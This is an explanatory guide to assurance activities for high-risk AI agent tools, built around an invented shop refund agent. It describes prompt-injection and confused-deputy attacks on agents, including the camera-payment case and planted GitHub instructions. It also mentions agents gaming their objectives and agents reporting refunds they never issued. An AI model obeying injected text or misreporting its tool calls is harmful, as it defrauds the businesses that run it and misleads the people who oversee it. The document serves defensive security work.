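# Extra assurance for high-risk AI agent tools: threat modelling, penetration testing, abuse testing, failure testing and monitoring validation

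## What agent tools are, and what functional testing leaves unproven

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works on a task over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out. It acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call to read data or change something outside itself, for example to search a database, send an email, run a program or pay out money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product teams, distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which alter records or send messages. It adds that one agent can serve as a tool for another, and gives refund approval in customer service as an example of work that suits an agent.

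Before a company lets an agent use a tool, its engineers normally run functional tests, which check that the tool and the agent using it produce the specified result for legitimate requests. A tool that fetches the weather may need no other testing. A tool that could do serious harm needs more, and engineers can add threat modelling, penetration testing, abuse testing, failure testing and monitoring validation. All five are assurance activities, meaning they produce evidence on whether the tool's controls are the right ones and whether they work. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects harm, such as a spending cap, an approval step or an alert.

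The case for extra assurance rests on what functional tests cannot show, which is easiest to see by following a single tool call from start to finish.

### How a tool call works

The model never runs anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only writes a structured request. Other software, usually the developer's own application, carries the request out and reports back. One call goes through six steps:

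1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a definition of every available tool. The definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's arguments and their types. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, these definitions go into the system message, so the model reads them as text alongside its other instructions.
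2. The model chooses. It either answers in prose or names one or more tools to call.
3. The model fills in the arguments, such as an order number and an amount. A strict mode can force the arguments to fit the schema. This guarantees that the amount is a number, and guarantees nothing about whether it is the right number.
4. The application attaches a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller to the service behind the tool. The model normally has no access to it.
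5. The service executes the request. Only at this point does anything outside the conversation change.
6. The application adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then makes another call or gives its final answer.

Anyone who can write into a tool's description, or into a result the model will read, has some influence over the model's next call. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails or web pages, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Developers have firmer control in steps 4 and 5, where ordinary code can refuse a request whatever the model wrote. OpenAI's guide recommends moving work from the model into code. For example, if the application already knows which order a customer has selected, the developer should define a `submit_refund()` tool with no arguments and let the code supply the order number, so the model can't get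 it wrong.

Many developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of writing their own connections between agents and tools. MCP is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools hosted on servers. The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. Once the model has picked a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments and gets back a result or an error. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That revision also removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity, and any copy of the server can answer it.

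A server that keeps no state between requests has to check each request afresh. The official tools page of the Model Context Protocol applies this to handles, which are identifiers (for a shopping basket, say) that a model passes from one call to the next. Where callers authenticate, holding a handle should confer no rights, and the server should check on every call that the caller may use it. The same reasoning applies to an order number. The page also requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, and it advises clients to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, set timeouts and keep logs. The message format enforces none of this, so a server with no access control will still answer `tools/call` correctly and pass a functional test.

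Labels on tools have the same weakness. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) described four behavioural annotations that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether it is idempotent (repeating a request has the same effect as making it once) and whether it interacts with the open world. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabelled tool counts as destructive and not idempotent. But all four annotations are only hints, and clients must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. A developer can label a refund tool idempotent even though it pays out twice when a request is repeated.

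Testing should therefore cover the whole tool integration rather than the function alone. The integration includes the tool, its description, credentials, permissions and server, and the code that connects it to the agent.

### The refund tool

One invented example will run through everything that follows. An online shop uses an agent to answer customer support emails. The agent reads each email, looks up the order in question and, where the shop's policy allows, calls `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. Its specification is short:

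- The agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, counting email reads, order lookups and refunds.
- Refunds of up to £200 go through without human approval. Anything larger waits for a member of staff.
- The agent uses one service credential for all customers. The payment service sees the same caller whoever wrote the email, and the credential works for every order in the shop.

Nothing here is exotic. OpenAI's function-calling guide lists refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what a tool might do.

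### What functional tests check

Suppose a customer writes that a £35 kettle, order 1043, arrived cracked. Functional tests check this case at four levels. A schema test sends the tool malformed arguments, such as a missing order number or an amount in words, and checks that it returns an error. A second test checks that the agent picks the right tools, looking the order up before refunding it. A third checks that the agent passes the right arguments, order 1043 and £35 rather than the order's full £80. The last checks the outcome, which should be exactly one £35 refund in the payment records and a reply telling the customer about it. A decent test suite also includes cases where the agent should not issue the refund itself, such as a £250 claim that must go to a human or a return made after the deadline.

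Public benchmarks for tool-calling agents score much the same things. The closest to the refund example is the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks set in a simulated shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a policy document to follow. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to hear how much two different options would save. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle to the right card and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The database and the messages are each scored 0 or 1, and the two scores are multiplied, so the agent must get both right.

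Researchers still compare the final database with the goal state, as *Counsel* (2026) describes, and later versions have mostly widened the range of situations. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also call tools, as in a technical support call where both sides change settings. *CAST* (2026) evaluates agents on τ-trait, which has 218 tasks involving customers with varied personalities and adds telecoms and telehealth to the original shop and airline settings.

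Scoring by end state is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that it can miss policy violations. An agent can process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still receive full marks because the database ends up in the correct state. The benchmark's tools are also deterministic functions on a simulated database, so a payment never stalls halfway. A high score is good evidence that an agent can do the job, but very little evidence of what happens when the systems around it malfunction.

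### Why one pass is weak evidence

Functional testing is also harder for agents than for most conventional software because the same request can lead to different actions on different days. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in its context, and changes in the environment. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that this variation makes ordinary unit tests on an agent's output flaky.

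Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits writing code, where a programmer can generate ten candidates and keep one that works, but not issuing refunds, where every attempt takes effect.

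If attempts are independent, an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing it eight times in a row. At a 99% pass rate, the chance is 92%. An agent that gets 99.9% of refunds right has only a 37% chance of processing a thousand without a mistake.

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n trials, c of them successful, by dividing the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For k = 8, nine successes in ten trials give 9/45, or 20%, while ten out of ten give 100%. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, the estimates from many batches of ten average out to the correct 43%, but an estimate from a single batch that small can be far off.

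The simple power formula also wrongly assumes that every task is equally hard. In the original 2024 experiments GPT-4o, long since superseded, passed about 61% of retail attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The gap means that the model passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time, with an unstable group in between. A shop's engineers can find the unstable cases and deal with them individually.

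A large share of tasks can pass on some runs and fail on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which ran 87 tasks five times each, 24 passed at least once and only 12 of those passed every time. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, 15 of 32 scenarios passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 had mixed results. Yet the overall quality score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) also found that average success rates shifted by only about one percentage point between full repeats. Averages are therefore stable enough to rank models by, but they don't show whether an agent will handle a particular refund case reliably. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), published scores too often rest on a single run.

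So far, better models have reduced the problem only slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define by consistency, robustness to disturbances and an agent's ability to predict its own failures. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine.

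A team should run each important refund case many times and report the results for each case separately. If a case passes n runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, that upper limit is about 3%. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, and at 10,000 calls a day, that error rate would still mean ten wrong calls daily.

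### Specified results and forbidden results

Repeating functional tests gives better evidence that a tool works as specified, but not that it is secure. A functional test shows that a specified input gives a specified result, such as a particular email about a kettle leading to a particular refund. A security or safety claim is that no reachable input or fault leads to a forbidden result, such as a refund to someone who didn't buy the goods. No finite number of passed tests proves such a claim, because a single counterexample would refute it.

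The 3/n rule does not make the argument sound, because it holds only when future cases come from the same population as the tested ones. That is a fair assumption for ordinary customers, but attackers choose their inputs. If one phrasing in a million gets the agent to pay out wrongly, random testing will almost certainly miss it, while a fraudster who finds it once can send it every day. The rule is also unreliable for faults, because they cluster. A payment service that is down for an hour affects every refund in that hour, however rare outages are on average.

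A reviewer can still establish that some controls work in every case, if those controls are written in ordinary code. If the refund server itself compares the amount with £200 and holds anything larger, a reviewer can read the comparison and see that it works for every amount. If the limit is written only in the agent's instructions, it works only when the model follows it. τ-bench contains both kinds of rule. Its tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but in the airline tasks the agent itself has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

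Even a limit enforced in code leaves much unproven. The reviewer can be certain it holds only if every route to the money passes through that line of code. Many small refunds, each within the limit, may add up to a large loss. The payment service may also fail even when the code behaves correctly, and somebody has to notice any problem that the controls miss.

### The five activities

Each of these open points falls under one of the five assurance activities. For each activity, the table gives a defect in the refund tool that the other four would be slow to find. A tool with any of these defects could still pass every functional test.

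| Activity | Question | Input | Output | Refund-tool defect it readily reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Who or what could cause harm through this tool, by which path, and what should stop it? | Design documents, data flows, list of credentials and permissions | Ranked paths to harm, each with a control or a gap | The design limits each refund but not the daily total, so 1,000 refunds of £200 would break no rule |
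| Penetration testing | Can an attacker break into or through the tool integration by exploiting a technical weakness? | A test copy of the system, written authorisation, an agreed scope | Demonstrated weaknesses with steps to reproduce them | The refund server accepts requests sent to it directly, without a valid credential |
| Abuse testing | Can someone get a harmful result from a tool that works as built? | The working agent, attack goals, a set of hostile or misleading messages | The share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, with transcripts and records of the actual calls | A well-written email persuades the agent to refund goods that the policy excludes |
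| Failure testing | Do the agent and its safeguards respond safely when a tool or its dependencies fail? | A list of faults and a way of causing them on purpose | The agent's behaviour under each fault, and the resulting state of the records | The payment service pays but its reply times out, the agent tries again, and the customer gets the money twice |
| Monitoring validation | Would logging, alerting and response work from end to end if harm occurred? | Harmless test events with a known time and content | Which events raised an alert, how long each took, and who responded | The alert for unusual refunds goes to the mailbox of an employee who has left |

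These activities overlap. A penetration tester may well notice that there is no daily limit, and an abuse tester may come across the double payment by accident. But a team that relies on chance findings will miss things. Only threat modelling sets out to list missing controls, such as the daily limit, while the other four activities mostly examine existing ones.

### Other names, and older roots

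These activities also go by other names that are used loosely, "red teaming" most of all. In conventional security, it means that a team plays a realistic adversary against an organisation, using any technical or human route that works. In AI, it more often means abuse testing. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), for example, applies the term to sending an agent prompts that push it to misuse its tools. The Alliance, an industry body, also warns that PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for such tests, scores what an agent writes and cannot observe which tools it called. An agent may report a refund it never issued, or say it won't issue one and then do so, so a "red team" result based on replies alone is incomplete evidence about a tool.

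"Adversarial testing" usually includes abuse testing, and sometimes penetration testing too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term more narrowly, for a way of catching, during development, agents that exploit loopholes in their objectives. "Chaos testing" is failure testing, typically done by disabling parts of a running system, but the same agencies class it as red teaming in their guidance. Only "threat modelling" has a fairly settled meaning. When a supplier reports that it has red-teamed a product, it is sensible to ask what the testers attacked, what they were trying to achieve and how they recorded the result.

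The division is older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guide to technical security testing, Special Publication 800-115, in 2008. The guide divides techniques into three groups: reviewing documents and configurations, finding and analysing targets, and confirming weaknesses by exploiting them. The last group includes penetration testing and social engineering, in which testers try to talk employees into breaking the rules. Abuse testing is the closest equivalent of social engineering for AI agents.

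NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, contains most of the rest. Control SA-11 requires developers to test what they build, and lists threat modelling and penetration testing as separate enhancements. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing by the organisation that runs the system, with red-team exercises as an enhancement. Another enhancement requires organisations to disrupt a system deliberately to see how it copes, and a further one requires them to test their intrusion monitoring at regular intervals.

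Of the standards, IEC 62443-4-1, published in 2018 for makers of industrial control products, most clearly distinguishes functional tests from other kinds of testing. Its verification practice begins with tests of security requirements, which are functional tests of security features. It then requires separate tests of whether each mitigation in the threat model works, vulnerability testing with abuse cases and malformed input, and penetration testing. It also specifies how independent the testers must be from the developers.

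This scheme needs one large adjustment for a refund agent. The older documents were written for software that mostly gives the same response to the same request, so a tester could try an attack once and record whether it worked. An agent's response can vary, so the tester has to try each attack many times and record how often it works.

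## Threat modelling: finding the paths to harm before testing

Threat modelling works from a system's design, so engineers can do it before any code exists, with a diagram and a few hours of discussion. For a high-risk tool, it should come before the other four assurance activities because it produces the claims they test.

The procedure has seven steps. A team lists the assets and actions at stake, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, names the actors, traces paths to harm, assigns a control to each path, and turns each control into a claim that a test could refute. The refund tool is small enough to work through all seven steps here.

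### Drawing the refund tool

The assets are whatever the shop would mind losing: its money, its customers' names, addresses and order histories, the service credential, and the accuracy of its payment records. The agent can take four actions: read emails, look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. A reply can disclose a customer's address to a stranger, a risk that is easy to overlook because replies seem harmless next to payments. For each action, the team writes down the worst plausible result and whether anyone could undo it. For example, the shop might recover some of the money from a wrong refund, but it can't take back an address it has disclosed.

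Next comes a data-flow diagram, which shows people, programs and data stores as boxes and the data passing between them as arrows. The team marks a trust boundary wherever an arrow joins two parties that it trusts to different degrees. The refund tool's diagram has eight arrows worth listing:

| Flow | What it carries | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer to agent | An email, which anyone can write | Public to shop |
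| 2. Order database to agent | Order details, including delivery notes that customers typed | Apparently none, but the notes are public text |
| 3. Model to application | A proposed call, such as a £35 refund on order 1043 | Model output to ordinary code |
| 4. Application to refund server | The call plus the shared credential | Agent's software to payment software |
| 5. Refund server to payment service | An instruction to pay | Shop to outside company |
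| 6. Payment service to agent | A confirmation, an error message or nothing at all | Outside company to model |
| 7. Agent to staff | A claim above £200, with the agent's summary | Model output to human judgement |
| 8. Agent to customer | A reply | Shop to public |

Flow 2 crosses a trust boundary, which an engineer might miss because the shop owns the database. A customer wrote the delivery note stored there, and a fraudster can put the same text in a delivery note as in an email. Data therefore deserves only as much trust as the person who wrote it, wherever the shop stores it.

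Flow 3 matters most because the model reads public text, so the shop can't trust the model's output any more than it trusts the public. Any limit the shop depends on has to be enforced in ordinary code on the far side of that boundary. The diagram also shows a control the shop already has, perhaps by luck. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount but no destination. If the payment service always returns money to the card that paid, nobody can trick the agent into sending a refund to a different account.

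### What agents change

The contents of a text field can decide what an agent does next, which is rarely true of ordinary software. This makes indirect prompt injection possible. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such attacks on a test system built around Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which shopping agents pay with cryptographically signed authorisations called mandates.

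In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing at most $50. The seller's catalogue claims that the buyer may need to allow up to $80, and the seller's price tool returns a range from $50 to $80. A second agent is supposed to escalate any amount above the user's limit, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept deviations that the context seems to justify, so it raises no warning. The user approves, and the seller charges $80. Every signature is valid, but the signatures protect the transaction only from the moment of signing. The seller had misled the agents before then, using only text and a misleading quote.

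Tool results also flow back into the model, so flows 2 and 6 need as much scrutiny as the customer's email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can use this two-way link to send instructions to the model.

Permissions also combine across tools. A tool that looks up any order and a tool that sends replies each seem harmless, but together they let a stranger ask for anybody's address and receive it by email. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish them. A review of either capability alone could easily have missed the problem. For this reason, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as a property of the whole system,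 not of the model alone.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that causes harm even though every tool works and everyone means well. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in its email to colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for an efficient day and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment.

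### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority for something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the name in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

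In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same thing happening to an agent. An organisation has an agent approve procurement and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent alters contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity.

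The agencies' scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such attacks occur, but Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a closely related attack on their test platform. One service issued payment credentials for many merchants and kept them in a shared store without recording which merchant each belonged to. A small merchant could replay transaction references and receive credentials belonging to a rival's customer, because the service checked that the caller was a legitimate merchant but not that the credentials had been issued for that merchant.

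The refund agent has the same weakness, because its one credential works for every order. To fix this, the shop has to send the customer's identity to the tools without passing it through the model. The application verifies the customer, for instance with a login link, because a sender's address is easy to forge. Code then attaches the verified identity to each call, and the lookup and refund tools check that the order belongs to that customer. Since the model never handles the identity, no email can change it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which presents software for running agents under explicit permissions, also lists the confused deputy among its main threats and addresses it with authorisation that takes account of context.

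### From paths to testable claims

After drawing the diagram, the team lists the actors. For the refund tool, these include a fraudster, a real customer who exaggerates, an employee with access to the agent's prompt, and a supplier whose software an attacker has taken over. The list should also include accidents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework developed at Singapore's government technology agency, sorts failures into three kinds: the agent itself fails, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Only outside manipulation requires an attacker. Asking about all three at every flow takes little effort and helps the team avoid thinking only of fraudsters.

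The team then traces paths in both directions. It works forwards from each input to see how far a hostile or mistaken one could travel, and backwards from each loss to see what would have to happen just before it. By working backwards from a loss of £200,000 in a day, the team can find the missing daily limit without running anything.

The threat model lists a control for each path or, if there is none, records the path as a gap. The shop might close this gap by capping automatic refunds at £20,000 a day, which would cut the loss to a tenth but wouldn't prevent fraud.

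Last, the team rewrites every control as a claim that a test could disprove, such as "The refund server holds any refund that would take the day's total above £20,000, whatever the agent has read". "The agent resists manipulation" is too vague, because no test result would clearly contradict it. A good claim specifies the forbidden result, the component that should prevent it and, where possible, a number. If the control depends on the model's judgement, the claim has to be about a rate.

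| Threat | Control, written as a testable claim | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger sends requests straight to the refund server | The server rejects every request without a valid credential | Penetration testing |
| A customer obtains a refund or an address from someone else's order | The lookup and refund tools act only on the verified customer's own orders | Penetration testing |
| An email persuades the agent to refund excluded goods | Fewer than 1 in 100 prepared attacks succeed, and none obtains more than the customer paid | Abuse testing |
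| Many refunds, each within the £200 limit, add up | The server holds any automatic refund that would take the day's total above £20,000 | Abuse testing |
| The agent's summary misleads the employee who approves large claims | The approval screen shows the original email and order, and staff reject at least 19 in 20 planted false claims | Abuse testing |
| The payment service pays but its reply gets lost | Repeating a refund request never pays twice | Failure testing |
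| Wrong refunds go unnoticed | An unusual run of refunds alerts the person on duty within 15 minutes | Monitoring validation |

### What the established methods find

A team could produce such a table by discussion alone. Formal methods are meant to make the search depend less on who takes part, and they differ in where they direct the team's attention.

The best-known threat modelling method is STRIDE, from Microsoft. The name stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). As Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen explain in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, the analyst goes through the data-flow diagram and asks about the categories that apply to each type of element. These are spoofing and repudiation for people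 and outside systems, tampering, disclosure and denial of service for data flows and stores, and all six for programs. For the refund tool, the analyst would ask whether a customer could be an impostor or could deny having received a refund, then consider all six categories for the refund server.

This makes STRIDE better at analysing individual components than combinations of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites an application to a power-grid test system, where STRIDE was effective for analysing components but could miss threats that arise only from interactions between them. For example, an analyst might examine order lookup and email replies separately and never consider them together.

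The Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in 2025 in an attempt to adapt threat modelling to agents. It divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model through data, agent software and infrastructure to the wider ecosystem of other agents. The analyst looks for threats within and across these layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE and OWASP's lists do not cover an agent's reasoning and autonomous operation.

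In one comparison, an automated STRIDE analysis covered most of the threats found with MAESTRO, at least in part, but missed some. Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats to the payments protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which performs STRIDE analysis with a language model, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. Its 124 threat descriptions fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats. Two outside annotators judged the other 16 to be valid and distinct. STRIDE-GPT missed four of the seven accountability threats, such as gaps in audit trails, and four of the ten threats in which someone manipulates what the agent reads or does, but only one of the nine threats involving false authority.

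The comparison favours MAESTRO because the benchmark is a list that MAESTRO produced, which would omit any threat that both methods missed. However, all 124 descriptions matched something on the list, so STRIDE-GPT found nothing that MAESTRO had overlooked. Another language model decided which descriptions matched, and the researchers checked by hand only the matches it reported, so the true number of misses may be lower than 16. Both analyses also used the same account of the protocol's life cycle and security properties, which may have increased their agreement.

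OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The threats it lists include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, memory poisoning and cascading failures. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with case studies. Both are good for checking a finished threat model, since an analyst can ask whether each entry applies, but the analyst would not find this particular shop's lack of a daily cap in a general list.

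The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using both, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's separate list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in the models and may leave out attacks unique to agents. Khoo and colleagues consider threat modelling with MAESTRO or OWASP's white paper on agents highly complex, especially for developers without security training.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it on aircraft and vehicles. It starts from losses instead of attackers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how the analyst works from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that would prevent them. For each action, the analyst asks what happens if the system takes it when it shouldn't, fails to take it when it should, or takes it too early, too late or in the wrong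 order. The analyst also asks what happens if the action stops too soon or continues too long, which is more relevant to continuous actions such as braking than to refunds. For the refund tool, the timing question shows that the agent could issue a refund before the returned goods arrive, even if no one attacks the system and every component works as intended.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents' tools. For the calendar agent, they list everyone affected and what each person values, then identify a possible loss for each value, such as a leak of private information for privacy. They derive requirements from the losses, then turn the requirements into rules precise enough for software to enforce on tool calls. One rule keeps private event details out of emails to people who aren't allowed to see them. Another requires an email to every attendee directly after each change.

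They tested the approach in Alloy, a language for describing a system formally and checking every sequence of steps up to a set length. The checker soon found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result applies only to the formal model, and in a working agent the rules would depend on correct labels for private data. The test still shows how a hazard can be turned into a rule that ordinary code enforces.

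For a single tool like the refund tool, a sensible approach is to apply STRIDE to each flow and STPA's questions to each action, then check the result against the OWASP list. MAESTRO is worth the extra effort once several agents share tools or rely on each other's output.

### Quick screens for dangerous combinations

A company with hundreds of tools can't threat-model them all at once. Two rules of thumb help it decide which agents need attention first.

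Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text to an agent with all three may be able to make it send the private data out. Removing any one of the three blocks that route.

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" that October. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Both rules rest on the assumption that no model reliably ignores injected instructions.

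The refund agent breaks both rules. It has to read emails and send replies, but the shop can narrow its access to data. Once the tools check who owns an order, a hostile email can extract little beyond the sender's own details. The agent still has all three of Meta's properties, because the payment system is a sensitive system. Requiring human approval for every refund would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the shop relies on the £200 limit and the daily cap. Whether those are enough depends on the amounts of money involved, which neither rule considers.

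The rules have other gaps. The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent with no private data can pass and still lose money. Meta's rule covers more, but Willison objected in November 2025 that untrusted input and the power to change things are harmful together even without private data. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and can cancel deliveries has both. Neither rule covers accidents like the calendar agent's. Both also depend on classifying inputs correctly, so an engineer who treats the order database as trusted will get the wrong answer. Failing either rule is a good reason to build a full threat model, but a tool that moves money needs one even if the agent passes both.

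### How many threats analysts find and miss

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students who worked in teams to apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. The study covered three years of a university course. The researchers concluded that STRIDE was not difficult to learn but took a lot of time, and that the teams missed many threats.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 students, nearly all in pairs, to analyse a home-monitoring system in about two hours. Some teams examined the system diagram element by element, and others examined each interaction. Teams working by element found an average of 5.3 correct threats and those working by interaction found 5.9, which was not a significant difference. On average, 40% of the threats a team reported were correct when it worked by element, and 43% when it worked by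 interaction. In the original experiment, 110 students worked in larger teams and had about twice the time. Those teams averaged 14.3 correct threats by element and 11.6 by interaction, and 62% and 58% of their reported threats were correct.

Some of the errors came from strict marking, which counted a threat as wrong if the students left out its description. Mbaka and Tuma also didn't measure recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, so their figures don't show how many threats the students missed. Two teams found no correct threats and two found ten, although they had the same documents and similar training. A shop would therefore do well to have two or three people analyse the refund tool separately before they compare notes.

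The order of work may matter too. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts rank threats after finding them, with a variant in which they first identify the most important assets and risks. Participants using the variant found twice as many high-priority threats but fewer medium- and low-priority ones. For a refund tool, this suggests starting from the £200,000 loss and leaving minor threats for later.

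Beginners struggle with threats that arise from interactions between components. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) assessed student projects over several semesters and found that some teams proposed protections for individual components but did not address threats that arose between them.

None of these studies concerned AI agents, and most of the participants were students, so the numbers are a rough guide at best. There is even less evidence from the workplace. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, remark that few studies have examined how organisations use threat modelling. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat modelling makes products more secure, but a count of prevented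 losses would be more convincing than their opinion.

### Guesswork and stale models

A threat model is partly guesswork, and it can go out of date within weeks.

Most of the guesswork in threat modelling is in estimating likelihood, because a diagram can't show how often fraudsters will try a given trick. Scoring schemes make such judgements more consistent. Aviv and colleagues found that when eight people rated a selection of their threats, 111 of the 120 ratings matched the original severity band. But the raters all used the same rubric, so they could agree and still be wrong about which attacks will happen.

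Other results involve much less guessing. A team can show that the design contains a path to harm that no control would block, as with the missing daily cap. It can also record who accepted a gap and why. It can't show that the controls on the diagram work as intended, though testing can settle much of that question. Nor can it show that it has found every path, even after testing.

As for going out of date, the remedy is to decide beforehand which changes reopen the model:

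- The agent gains a tool, even one that only reads data, since it may combine badly with the others.
- A tool's description, permissions or credential changes.
- Text from a new source reaches the model.
- The developers change the model or its prompt.
- Someone raises a limit or removes an approval step.
- Another agent or team starts to rely on this agent's output.
- An incident or a test reveals a path that the team had not foreseen.

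Several of these changes look too small to need a security review. In the camera attack, a new release changed only a prompt. The procurement agent became more dangerous as other agents began to trust it, although its permissions stayed the same. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, exploits earlier permission decisions that the system never rechecked, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

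Software can catch many such changes. Aviv and colleagues recommend putting prompts, thresholds and tool permissions under version control, with a record of every change. The refund agent's application could also keep an approved copy of the server's `tools/list` response and block any tool whose description or schema no longer matches until someone has reviewed it. Many reviews will be short. For example, if the shop raises its automatic limit from £200 to £500, the diagram stays the same, but a fraudster needs only 40 refunds to reach the daily cap instead of 100. The team then has to check whether a 15-minute alert would still come in time.

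## Penetration testing of the tool, its server and its credentials

Penetration testing is needed to check two claims from the refund tool's threat model: that the refund server rejects every request without a valid credential, and that the lookup and refund tools act only on the verified customer's own orders. A penetration tester tries to disprove both by attacking a test copy of the system. For much of this work, the tester bypasses the agent and sends requests directly to the tool's server, as an intruder would.

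The server cannot reliably tell who wrote a request. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) showed in *ToFu*, using six agent frameworks, that someone who can write to the model can get a tool call they wrote executed, because the software around the model accepts any correctly formatted call as genuine. They conclude that a tool should treat every argument as potentially hostile, even one that fits the schema. Penetration testing covers what the server does with a hostile request once it arrives, while abuse testing covers how an attacker steers the model.

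### From permission to retest

NIST's 2008 guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. For a tool integration, it helps to split the work a little more finely.

The owner signs a document that authorises the test and names the systems to be tested, the dates, the permitted methods and a person who can stop the work. For the refund tool, the scope would include test copies of the agent's application, the refund server and the order database. It would exclude the payment company's own servers, because the shop can't give anyone permission to attack another firm's systems. The tester uses the payment company's test mode instead, and the report records that nobody tested the real service.

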